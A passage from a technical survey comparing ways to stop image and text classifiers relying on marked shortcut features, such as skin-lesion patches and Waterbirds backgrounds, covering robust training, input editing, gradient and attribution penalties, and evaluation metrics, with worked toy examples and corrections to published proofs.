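$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, $\epsilon$ is a change to the image, and multiplying it by the mask restricts it to the marked pixels. The maximum picks the most harmful change, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

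The replacement set here contains every image in which the value of each marked pixel has changed by at most $\kappa$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\kappa=0.03$ permits only slight variations, so a blue patch stays blue, while $\kappa=1$ permits any colour. The set includes an image with skin painted over the patch only if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the biggest pixel change this involves.

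Finding the maximum exactly is usually impossible for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues approximate it in three ways. A model with one core feature $c$ and one marked feature $s$ is enough to show how they work:

$$\text{logit}=\mathrm{ReLU}(2c+ws)-1$$

The logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and a positive logit means "malignant". Suppose a photograph of a melanoma has $c=1$ and $s=0$, and alterations can vary $s$ between $-1$ and $1$. The unaltered photograph has a logit of 1 for any weight $w$, so its prediction is correct but provides no information about $w$.

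Avg-Ex replaces the maximum with an average. For each training photograph, it draws several samples of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, adds each to the marked pixels, and averages the resulting losses. Heo and colleagues note that Singla and colleagues had already used this method on ImageNet photographs. With $w=3$, the toy model is wrong whenever $s$ is below $-1/3$. Noise with $\sigma=1$ reaches that region in about 37% of draws, but noise with $\sigma=0.03$ almost never does. Heo and colleagues tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.03 to 2.

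PGD-Ex searches for a damaging change using projected gradient descent, a standard way to construct inputs that fool a network. At each step, the algorithm computes how the loss changes with the marked pixels, changes their values in the direction that increases the loss, and resets any total change larger than $\kappa$ to that limit. Heo and colleagues used seven steps and then trained the model on the altered image. In the toy model with $w=3$, lowering $s$ increases the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the search moves from 0 to $-0.5$ and then to $-1$, where the logit is $-1$ and the answer is wrong.

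The search can also fail. Suppose a benign photograph has $c=1$ and $s=-0.9$. The ReLU is off there, so the logit is $-1$, the answer is correct, and the gradient is zero. The search stays where it is, although $s=1$ would give a logit of 4 and a confident wrong answer. The loss that PGD-Ex finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst loss.

IBP-Ex computes an upper bound instead, using interval bound propagation. This method starts with a range of values for each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

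For the melanoma with $c=1$ and $s$ in $[-1,1]$, the calculation is:

| Step | $w=0.5$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $ws$ | $[-0.5,\,0.5]$ | $[-3,\,3]$ |
| $2c+ws$ | $[1.5,\,2.5]$ | $[-1,\,5]$ |
| after ReLU | $[1.5,\,2.5]$ | $[0,\,5]$ |
| logit | $[0.5,\,1.5]$ | $[-1,\,4]$ |

With $w=0.5$, the whole range is positive. This certifies the prediction, meaning it proves that no permitted value of $s$ can change it. With $w=3$, the range includes negative logits, so there is no certificate.

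A model can still depend on $s$ when its label is certified. With $w=0.5$, the probability of malignancy varies between 0.62 and 0.82, and the certificate holds for any $w$ between $-1$ and $1$. Training can reduce $w$ further because the loss at a probability of 0.62 is still well above zero. But training can also lower that loss by increasing the weight on $c$, which makes the label harder to flip without reducing the effect of $s$ on the logit.

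For several classes, IBP-Ex computes the loss from the lowest possible logit of the correct class and the highest possible logits of all the others. There may be no single altered photograph that produces all of these values at once, so the bound can be much higher than the true worst-case loss. Take two hidden units that both compute $1+s$ and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but each unit has the range $[0,2]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[-2,2]$ for their difference. The method thus penalises some parameter settings whose function ignores $s$. Other settings compute the same function with zero weight on $s$ and avoid this penalty, so the lowest possible loss for that function is unaffected.

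This looseness accumulates over layers, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. They start training with $\kappa=0$ and increase it gradually, usually to the largest value at which training still converges. On the ISIC data, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training and IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long. They also use two theorems about a simpler type of model to argue that robust training needs less smoothing than an attribution penalty does.

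### Editing the input

Other methods replace the marked features instead of perturbing them. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) defines several such objectives for models that answer questions about pictures. The features are boxes around detected objects rather than pixels. Each box is described by a list of numbers, and human annotations determine which boxes matter for the question. Let $x_{\text{core}}$ be the input with the marked features replaced by a fill-in value, and $x_{\text{marked}}$ the input with the core features replaced instead.

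Sufficiency trains the model to give the correct answer from the core features alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Suff}}=\ell\big(f(x_{\text{core}}),y\big)$$

This keeps the label on one altered version of each input. It trains the model to predict from the core features alone, but not to ignore the other features when they are present. On the ISIC data, a classifier that predicts "benign" whenever a patch is present, and otherwise uses the lesion, gets a perfect Sufficiency score.

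Uncertainty removes the core features and asks the model to give every class the same probability:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Unc}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{uniform}\,\|\,f(x_{\text{marked}})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. If a model is given a patch without a lesion and assigns 90% probability to "benign", the loss is about 0.51.

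Uncertainty is not an invariance requirement, because it changes the core features and requires the output to change as well. It penalises any model that predicts from the patch alone, but a model can satisfy it and still use the patch whenever a lesion is visible. The uniform target is also questionable for unbalanced data. In this setup, 10.5% of the ISIC photographs show malignant lesions, so without a lesion to examine, the best estimate of the probability of malignancy is 10.5%, not 50%. An earlier, stronger objective by Chang and colleagues trained the model to predict any class except the correct one. With two classes, this would teach the skin classifier that a patch without a lesion means cancer.

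Inv-DA is the closest of these objectives to the requirement on the output. It leaves a random selection $r$ of the marked features in place and compares the prediction with the one from the core features alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Inv-DA}}=\mathbb E_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{core}})\,\|\,f(x_{\text{core}\cup r})\big)$$

The formula contains no label, so a constant function satisfies it. Its replacement set contains every version of the input made by filling in any combination of the marked features. A picture with ten marked boxes has 1,024 such versions, and training samples them one at a time. Ying and colleagues left Inv-DA out of their final method after an attribution penalty did better in tuning. They call that penalty "Invariance", as do Dembinsky and colleagues, although it constrains the attribution scores and not the outputs directly.

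### What to put in place of the marked features

All of these objectives depend on the fill-in value. Ying and colleagues compared five options on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, using Sufficiency plus a term that aligns the model's attributions with the human ones. Accuracy on the development set was 70.7% when they replaced every number in a box with $-1$, 69.9% with added Gaussian noise, 69.3% with a box from another example, 68.6% with zeros, and 46.1% when they shuffled the numbers within and between boxes. They chose $-1$, although noise did slightly better with the alignment term alone. The top four results are close enough that their order could easily differ on another dataset.

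A fill-in value can also become a new shortcut. If each ISIC patch is replaced with a grey square, only benign photographs will contain grey squares. A network can then learn to predict "benign" from a grey square, satisfying both Sufficiency and Inv-DA without using the lesion in those photographs. Filling the patches with realistic synthetic skin would reduce this problem, as would adding the same grey squares to malignant photographs.

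Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, take the replacements from other photographs. One of their test cases is Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land. They coarsely mark the bird and the background in 287 pictures and use these to train a detector that separates the two in all the others. A second network fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background. During training, the program pastes a randomly chosen bird onto a randomly chosen background and keeps the bird's label.

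The pasted background is independent of the bird's class, so it gives no information about the label:

$$P(y\mid\text{bird},\text{background})=P(y\mid\text{bird})$$

The best possible prediction on these pictures therefore ignores the background, even though the loss never compares two outputs. This holds only to the extent that the detector separates bird and background cleanly. Training the classifier only on recombined pictures also helps, because the originals would bring the correlation back.

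Choosing backgrounds at random does not require knowing which ones show water. Roder and Schweighofer pick one of the two bird classes with equal probability and then take a background from that class. In the training set, 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds have land backgrounds, but only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds do. Almost exactly half of the sampled backgrounds therefore show land, as they would if someone had labelled and balanced them. Sampling equally from all pictures would give 74% land. The background would still be independent of the bird, but the classifier would train on fewer water scenes.

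### Why noise on the marked features may not be enough

Avg-Ex adds noise to the marked features rather than replacing them, so the noisy version can still carry information about the label. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues shows how much this can matter when many features are marked.

The task is to predict a number $y$ using linear regression. There are $D$ irrelevant features, all exactly equal to $y$ in the training data, and one core feature, which equals $y$ plus random error with variance $1/K$, so a larger $K$ makes the core feature more accurate. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels of the same colour is a natural example of the irrelevant features, since its 2,500 pixels carry nearly the same information.

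Under Avg-Ex, each irrelevant feature gets a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the core feature gets $K/(D+K)$. The total weight on the irrelevant features is

$$\frac{D}{D+K}$$

| Accuracy of the core feature | $D=1$ | $D=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $K=10$ | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| $K=100$ | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With $K=1$ and 100 irrelevant copies, the model gives 99% of its weight to features it should ignore. A single noisy copy is unreliable, but the average of 100 is a very good estimate of $y$ because the errors mostly cancel.

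The proof in the appendix treats every noisy feature as a separate measurement of $y$ and weights each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The noise variance is 1, so each copy has precision 1 and the core feature has precision $K$. Dividing by the total precision gives the weights above. (The appendix prints $D+K$ for the variance of the combined estimate, where the formula needs $1/(D+K)$, but the weights in the proposition are correct.)

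The proof also makes several simplifying assumptions, and some of them affect the result:

- It sets the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to 1 "without loss of generality". For other values, the total becomes $D/(D+K\sigma^2)$, so more noise helps. With $D=100$, $K=10$ and $\sigma=2$, it falls from 0.91 to 0.71.
- It leaves out the ordinary loss on unaltered data, which Avg-Ex includes. With $\alpha=1$, adding this loss back raises the total to $2D/(2D+K)$. For $K=1$, that is 0.67 with one copy and 0.995 with 100.
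- It assumes no prior knowledge about $y$. If $y$ instead has a known variance, all the weights shrink, but the ratio between irrelevant and core weights stays the same.
- It draws separate noise for each copy. If all the copies shift together, their errors no longer cancel, and the total is $1/(1+K\sigma^2)$ for any $D$.

The assumption of separate noise matters most in practice. Adding noise to each pixel separately satisfies it, but recolouring a whole patch at once applies a shared shift. With $K=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the irrelevant weight stays at 0.50 under a shared shift even with 2,500 pixels, but rises to 0.9996 under separate noise. Choosing a better replacement set can therefore avoid the effect of dimension without changing the model.

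Heo and colleagues present the result as a curse of dimensionality for robust training in general, arguing that the inner maximum gets harder to find as the number of features grows. But the proposition only covers averaging over noise. In a linear model, the largest change in output that the permitted replacements can cause is $\kappa\sum_d|w_d|$, summed over the marked features. Spreading the same total weight over more copies does not reduce it. Interval bounds calculate this maximum exactly, so IBP-Ex would not have the same problem in a linear model. Deep networks have separate problems, because the bounds become loose and the gradient search can fail.

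Heo and colleagues respond to the limit by adding an attribution penalty to PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex. The proposition gives little support for this remedy. In linear regression, averaging the squared error over the noise gives

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon\big(y-w\cdot(x+\epsilon\odot m)\big)^2=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\sum_{d:\,m_d=1}w_d^2$$

The last sum is the squared input gradient on the marked features, so training with noise already includes an attribution penalty with weight $\sigma^2$. Adding a second penalty has the same effect as increasing the noise. If combining the two works better in a neural network, the improvement must come from something else, such as the network's curvature.

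## Does zero attribution make a model ignore a feature?

Consider a model with one core feature $c$ and one shortcut $s$:

$$f(c,s)=c+4\,(3s^2-2s^3)$$

Let $f$ be the logit for "benign", $c$ a summary of the lesion, and $s$ the opacity of a coloured patch, from 0 (no patch) to 1 (a solid patch). In every training photograph, $s$ is either 0 or 1. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $s$ is $24s(1-s)$, which is zero at both values, so an input-gradient penalty is zero on all the training data. Even so, adding a solid patch raises the logit by 4. For a melanoma with $c=-2$, the model gives a 12% probability of being benign without a patch and 88% with one.

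Zero attribution on the training data therefore does not make a model ignore a feature. This function has $P(f)=0$ but still relies heavily on the patch.

Comparing outputs instead of gradients does not help if the altered inputs are too close to the originals. Raising the opacity from 0 to 0.1 changes the logit by only 0.112, but the gradient reaches 2.16 over the same range, so a penalty on the largest gradient there would discourage this function. Close to $s=0$, the output changes by about $12s^2$ and the gradient by about $24s$, so the gradient is more sensitive to small perturbations.

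That advantage disappears if the function is completely flat near the training values:

$$f(c,s)=c+8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.25)-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.75)$$

Adding a patch also raises this logit by 4, but the entire increase occurs between $s=0.25$ and $s=0.75$. Measuring outputs or gradients under perturbations smaller than 0.25 cannot detect this increase. The replacement set has to cover the values that the shortcut actually takes. Here, comparing the outputs at $s=0$ and $s=1$ is enough.

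### When a small gradient does guarantee a small change

Suppose $x'$ differs from $x$ only in the marked features, and move from one to the other in a straight line. Adding up the changes along the way gives

$$f(x')-f(x)=\int_0^1 \big(m\odot\nabla f(x+t(x'-x))\big)\cdot(x'-x)\,dt$$

The mask $m$ can appear in the integral because $x'-x$ is zero everywhere else. If the masked gradient has length at most $\delta$ at every point on the line, then

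$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta\,\|x'-x\|$$

This is the mean-value inequality. It also holds for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at a finite number of points along a typical line. In the cubic example, the gradient reaches its maximum of 6 at $s=0.5$, so the inequality limits the patch's effect to at most 6, compared with a true effect of 4.

The distance can be large when many features are marked. If every pixel in a 50 by 50 greyscale patch changes by 1, the distance is $\sqrt{2500}=50$. To guarantee that the logit changes by at most 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be 0.002 or less.

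The condition also has to hold for every partly transparent patch on the line, although such patches may never appear in a clinic's photographs. This makes it stricter than an invariance requirement, which only asks for the same output with and without a patch. The function $c+4s(1-s)$ meets the invariance requirement, but its gradient at $s=0$ is 4, so an attribution penalty would push training away from it.

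### Why a gradient penalty needs smoothing

Ross and colleagues' penalty constrains the gradient only at the training photographs, so something else, such as smoothing, has to limit it between them. Suppose the slope in $s$ is zero at $s=0$ and $s=1$, and its rate of change never exceeds $M$ in magnitude. The slope at any point is then at most $M$ times the distance to the nearer end, and the total change in output is at most $M/4$. A change of 4 needs $M$ to be at least 16 (in the cubic example it is 24), while $M=1$ would limit the patch's effect to 0.25. But weight decay strong enough to flatten the response to the patch will usually weaken the response to the lesion too.

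Heo and colleagues make a similar argument using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They consider a regression task with two features, of which the second is the shortcut. The correlation between the function's values at two inputs is

$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the length scale of feature $i$. A long length scale means that the function varies slowly in that feature. The length scales are themselves uncertain, and both values of $1/\theta_i^2$ have the same expected value, here called $\rho$. A small $\rho$ therefore means strong smoothing in both features.

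Their Theorem 1 adds the information that the gradient in the shortcut is zero at every training point. If the shortcut then changes by $\Delta$, the inferred function satisfies

$$f(x+[0,\Delta])-f(x)\;\ge\;2\Delta\rho\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\Delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Heo and colleagues conclude that the function can only be insensitive to the shortcut if $\rho$ is very small.

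Taken literally, the theorem cannot hold for all data. Reversing the sign of every label also reverses the inferred function, and a change and its negative cannot both exceed the same positive number. The hidden constants must therefore depend on the labels, and they can be negative, which makes the lower bound uninformative. The proof also treats some coefficients as fixed while averaging over the length scales that determine them. The theorem is better read as a heuristic for how the leftover sensitivity scales with $\rho$. The curvature argument supports the same practical conclusion with fewer assumptions, though it only shows that smoothing is sufficient. A function that ignores the patch and responds sharply to the lesion also has zero penalty, so the penalty gives training no reason to prefer it to the cubic.

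Theorem 2 concerns robust training. An input counts as covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold $\phi$, and the coverage $C$ is the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest covered one. A smaller $C$ is better, despite the name. The theorem states that

$$|f(x+[0,\Delta])-f(x)|\le 2C\rho\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function and, in the proof, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to a training point. Better robust training lowers $C$, so it can reduce the sensitivity without any reduction in $\rho$.

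This bound leaves out a term. If every input is covered, $C$ is zero and the theorem implies that the output does not change at all, but a loss below $\phi$ still allows some variation. With squared error, two covered inputs with the same label can have outputs up to $2\sqrt\phi$ apart, which is 0.2 for $\phi=0.01$. If $L$ is the steepest slope in the shortcut, and each input is compared with covered inputs that have the same core feature and label, a correct version is

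$$|f(x+[0,\Delta])-f(x)|\le 2LC+2\sqrt\phi$$

The bound also shows why the size of the perturbations matters. For a melanoma without a patch, training on opacities up to 0.1 can leave $C$ as high as 0.9, while successful training on opacities up to 1 brings it to zero.

Heo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-layer network and two-dimensional data. The marked feature is on the vertical axis, so a classifier that ignores it has vertical boundaries. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical at every training point but curved between them. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary. IBP-Ex, which bounds the outputs over a whole range of values, produced nearly vertical boundaries without any weight decay. The example favours IBP-Ex because the network is small and only one feature is marked.

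They also analyse networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which the gradient on the marked features is exactly zero at the training points. Some units are off at a training photograph and switch on when the marked features change, so the gradient at that photograph contains no information about those units. The two-ReLU function above has this structure: both units are off at $s=0$, and at $s=1$ both are on and their slopes cancel. Heo and colleagues bound the change in output by the squared size of the weights times the distance moved. They write that the change is proportional to this quantity, but the proof only gives an upper limit. For example, large weights on the lesion raise the limit, but if the weights on the patch are zero, the output does not depend on the patch.

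Experiments by Ghitu and colleagues suggest that, in practice, much of the suppression of shortcuts often comes from weight decay. They varied the share of training images with masks and kept other settings fixed. For every method that used weight decay, accuracy on the worst-classified group of images hardly changed. On handwritten digits with a misleading patch, models trained with the ordinary gradient penalty became less accurate as weight decay moved away from its tuned value, but their accuracy did not depend on the share of images with masks. If removing masks makes no difference, the masked penalty is probably not suppressing the shortcut. The number of masks mattered somewhat more on a harder dataset of skin images.

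### Penalising the gradient over a region

The method of Ghitu and colleagues, which extends the penalty to a region around each training point, is a reply to the smoothing problem. They call it R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{R4}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

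Here $\xi$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the region. In the cubic example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ already gives a penalty of 2.16 at $s=0$ if the opacity cannot go below zero. For the two-ReLU function, the penalty stays zero until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.25.

To show that this limits reliance, Ghitu and colleagues assume that the masked gradient is at most $\delta^*$ throughout the region. They expand $f$ as a Taylor series and keep two terms, one with the gradient and one with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes. They then claim that $\delta^*$ bounds the Hessian as well, which gives

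$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\delta^*\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)$$

The claim about the Hessian is false in general. The function $0.001\sin(100s)$ has a slope of at most 0.1, but its second derivative reaches 10. The gradient and the second derivative also have different units, so measuring $s$ on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would divide the gradient by 100 and the second derivative by 10,000.

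The final inequality still holds because the mean-value inequality directly gives the stronger bound $\delta^*\varepsilon$. A straight line between two points in the region stays inside it, so the bound on the gradient holds along the whole line, and no assumption about the Hessian is needed.

The correction affects the comparison with earlier methods. Ghitu and colleagues argue that combining IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty leaves out the higher-order part of their bound, $\delta^*\varepsilon^2/2$. But IBP-Ex bounds the output across the region, and the output already includes the effects of all orders.

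They also compare the methods for a linear model with $k$ marked features, where $\tau$ is the largest permitted change in output. They conclude that IBP-Ex limits the norm of the marked weights to $\sqrt k\,\tau/\varepsilon$, while R4 limits it to $\tau$. The factor $\sqrt k$ comes from bounding each weight separately. The most damaging change of length $\varepsilon$ moves all the marked features together and alters the output by $\varepsilon$ times the norm of their weights, so the correct limit for IBP-Ex is $\tau/\varepsilon$ for any $k$. The R4 limit is also wrong, because $\tau$ measures a change in output and cannot also be the limit on a gradient. For a linear model, limiting the output change to $\tau$ is the same constraint as limiting the gradient to $\tau/\varepsilon$. R4 may still be easier to train in a deep network, but this proposition does not show that.

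### Three ways to approximate R4

Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways:

- Rand-R4 draws random changes to the marked features and keeps the worst result. More draws give a better estimate, but it can only underestimate the maximum.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change by projected gradient descent, as PGD-Ex does, so it can also underestimate the maximum.
- Cert-R4 applies the interval arithmetic of IBP-Ex to the gradient instead of the output, which gives an upper bound with the same looseness in large networks. The interval operations cost at most four times as much as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

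As printed, all three formulas measure how much the gradient differs from its value at the training point, $\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\|$, rather than the gradient's size. For $f=c+4s$, the gradient in $s$ is 4 everywhere, so all three scores are zero even though the patch changes the logit by 4. The objective itself would correctly give 4.

The toy network from the previous section, with logit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2c+ws)-1$, has the same problem. For $c=1$, $w=0.5$ and $s$ between $-1$ and 1, the unit is always on and the gradient is always 0.5. Cert-R4's printed formula therefore gives zero, while the probability of malignancy varies from 0.62 to 0.82. Ghitu and colleagues state that a small enough Cert-R4 bound means neither the prediction nor the gradient changes, but here only the gradient stays fixed. Adding the size of the gradient at the training point would fix all three formulas, since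 the gradient elsewhere cannot exceed that size plus the largest change. For Cert-R4, one could also use the endpoint of each interval further from zero.

Another problem with Adv-R4 is that its search, as printed, begins at the training input, where the movement is zero and its absolute value has no well-defined derivative. A random start would avoid this.

For text, Ghitu and colleagues take gradients with respect to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Rand-R4 replaces the marked words with random words from a list of known shortcut words. Adv-R4 goes through the marked words in order and replaces each with the word from the list that gives the largest gradient. Both methods check gradients only at real words, and no continuous path of real words connects one word to another. In the cubic example, if $s=0$ and $s=1$ stand for two words, the gradient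 is zero at both, but the outputs differ by 4. Comparing the two outputs would reveal the dependence.

### The gradient of which output?

A classifier computes one logit per class and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradients unchanged, even though it adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient.

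This matters if a penalty uses only the logit of the correct class, which is the usual choice when computing attributions. In the ISIC data, every photograph with a patch is benign. Take a classifier with the logits

$$z_{\text{benign}}=0,\qquad z_{\text{malignant}}=2-4s$$

for some lesion. The benign logit has zero gradient, so the penalty is zero. But adding a patch lowers the probability of malignancy from 88% to 12%. Any two-class classifier can be rewritten in this way, with a constant benign logit and the whole decision in the malignant one. For a network flexible enough to do so, $P(f)$ is zero for every $f$, and the penalty does not restrict the input-output map at all.

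Gradients of the loss or the log-probabilities do not have this problem, since they depend only on the predictions, but they can be small for other reasons. The following table shows absolute values of gradients when adding the patch changes the log-odds at a rate of 4. Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

| Gradient of | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
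| log-odds | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| loss, $-\log p$ | 2 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| sum of log-probabilities | 0 | 3.2 | 3.99 |

The loss gradient almost vanishes when the model is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random variation from training can then dominate it. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the sum of log-probabilities. This works well for confident predictions, but with two classes the gradient is zero when the predicted probability is exactly 50%, because the effects on the two classes cancel. For two classes, the gradient of the log-odds avoids both problems.

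A feature's gradient can also be large when the model relies on the feature only a little. Srinivas and Fleuret add $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, where $m$ is a frequency, not a mask. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change each component of the gradient by as much as $\epsilon m$, and $m$ can be any size.

### Scores that compare an input with a baseline

Other attribution methods compare the photograph with a baseline, such as a black image or a sample of training photographs. Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the total change in the feature. A feature's Shapley score, which the SHAP software estimates, is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

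Both scores can be zero for a feature that matters. Take

$$f(c,s)=c+4s(2c-1)$$

and a photograph with $c=1$ and a solid patch. Removing the patch lowers the logit from 5 to 1. With $c=0$ and $s=0$ as the baseline, the integrated-gradients score of the patch is $\int_0^1 4(2t-1)\,dt=0$. The Shapley score is also zero: adding the patch before the lesion changes the logit by $-4$, adding it afterwards changes it by $+4$, and the average is zero. Both methods credit the lesion with the entire difference of 5 from the baseline.

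If every patched training photograph has $c=1$, a penalty on either score is zero for all of them. Whatever the model does with patches, the penalty is also zero for photographs without one, because $s$ equals its baseline value there and contributes nothing.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about attribution methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

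The proof idea is clearest with a single feature. For a function $h(s)$, the two properties force the score to be

$$h(s)-\mathbb E_{S}\,h(S)$$

where $S$ comes from the baseline. Now fix any behaviour near the photograph, whether flat or steep. By changing $h$ further away, one can move the baseline average, and therefore the score, to any value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this, provided that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. A zero score is then compatible with any local behaviour.

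Bilodeau et al. state the consequence as a limit on tests. If a test uses only a feature's score to decide whether the model is sensitive to that feature, then in the worst case over models, its rate of correct detections cannot exceed its rate of false alarms, so it is no better than guessing. Researchers do draw this kind of inference. One study of clinical trials, which Bilodeau et al. cite, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

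More generally, attributions can change without any change in predictions, and *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) gives an example with integrated gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might not apply to the networks that training produces. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the features for which a small change had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and some other local methods did better on simple tables of data, but none of the methods clearly beat guessing on images. However, the image test treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a mask normally covers a whole region.

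With two features and a baseline of zero, a Shapley score of zero for $s$ at every combination of $c$ and $s$ implies that the model ignores $s$, though a zero score on one photograph does not. Setting $c=0$ in the formula gives $f(0,s)=f(0,0)$, and the remaining terms then give $f(c,s)=f(c,0)$. But a penalty is applied only to the training data, which again lack some combinations, such as a melanoma with a patch.

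Heo and colleagues tried an integrated-gradients penalty on images of a digit beside an area whose colour revealed the label. Average accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary training and 72.5% for a plain gradient penalty. This result comes from a single dataset, but it gives no reason to expect a more elaborate score to make a better penalty.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient does reveal whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. The function $Ks^2$ has zero gradient at $s=0$ for every $K$, yet if $K is large, even a change of 0.01 in $s$ changes the output substantially. Their proposition fixes one size of change for a whole class of models, which only works if the class limits curvature, as the smoothing condition does.

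### Occlusion

An occlusion score measures the effect of a replacement directly. If $x^{\text{fill}}$ is the photograph with a fill-in value in place of the marked features, the score is

$$f(x)-f(x^{\text{fill}})$$

The score is zero exactly when this one replacement leaves the output unchanged. Penalising the squared score is therefore an invariance requirement with a single altered version in each replacement set. The output may still change under other fill-ins. The following table compares the scores for three functions at $c=1$ and $s=1$, with a half-transparent patch ($s=0.5$) as the fill-in.

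| Function | Effect of adding a patch | Gradient in $s$ | Integrated gradients or Shapley | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c+4(3s^2-2s^3)$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| $c+4s(2c-1)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $c+12s-8s^2$ | 4 | $-4$ | 4 | 0 |

All three functions depend on the patch to the same extent, and each gets a zero from a different kind of score. Only the occlusion score has a simple fix. Filling in $s=0$ instead of $s=0.5$ would make it equal 4 in every row.

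Occluding pixels one at a time can miss a model's dependence on a patch, even with the right fill-in. Suppose the logit contains the term $4\max(s_1,s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two pixels of the patch, both equal to 1. Setting either pixel alone to zero changes nothing, because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero lowers the logit by 4. Patches consist of many nearly identical pixels, so this redundancy is likely. A useful occlusion score therefore requires replacing the whole marked region at once.

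Occlusion scores also depend on the choice of output. In the earlier example, the benign logit is constant, so an occlusion score based on it is zero for any replacement. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead. Accuracy is coarser because it changes only when a predicted class changes. If training compares probabilities and draws replacements from all the values the patch can take, the occlusion penalty becomes the average version of the invariance requirement.

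## What happens when the two kinds of constraint are tested against each other?

In theory, a gradient penalty can leave a model's reliance on the patch unchanged, while a constraint on the outputs limits that reliance directly. But the functions that demonstrate this were constructed for the purpose, and training might never produce them. Several research groups have therefore trained networks with each kind of constraint on the same data and compared the results.

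### Measuring a change in reliance

The most direct test is to edit the marked features and see how far the prediction moves. Most of the experiments measure accuracy instead.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of test examples it handles worst. For the ISIC photographs, Heo and colleagues use three groups: benign lesions with a patch, benign lesions without one, and malignant lesions. A classifier that depends on the patch tends to do badly on benign lesions without it, so a higher worst-group accuracy suggests that the classifier relies less on the patch.

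This measure can fail completely. The classifier from earlier that answers "benign" whenever it detects a patch, and otherwise diagnoses the lesion correctly, would score 100%, because none of the three groups contains a melanoma with a patch.

Relative core sensitivity (RCS), a measure from Singla and colleagues, compares the effects of noise in two regions:

$$\mathrm{RCS}=100\times\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}$$

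Here $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise on the marked features, and $a_S$ is the accuracy with noise on everything else. The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with the same average can have, so the best possible score is 100. If $a_C$ is 90% and $a_S$ is 60%, the RCS is 60. If $a_S$ falls to 40%, the RCS rises to 71, although $a_C$ has not changed. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming more fragile to noise on the core features.

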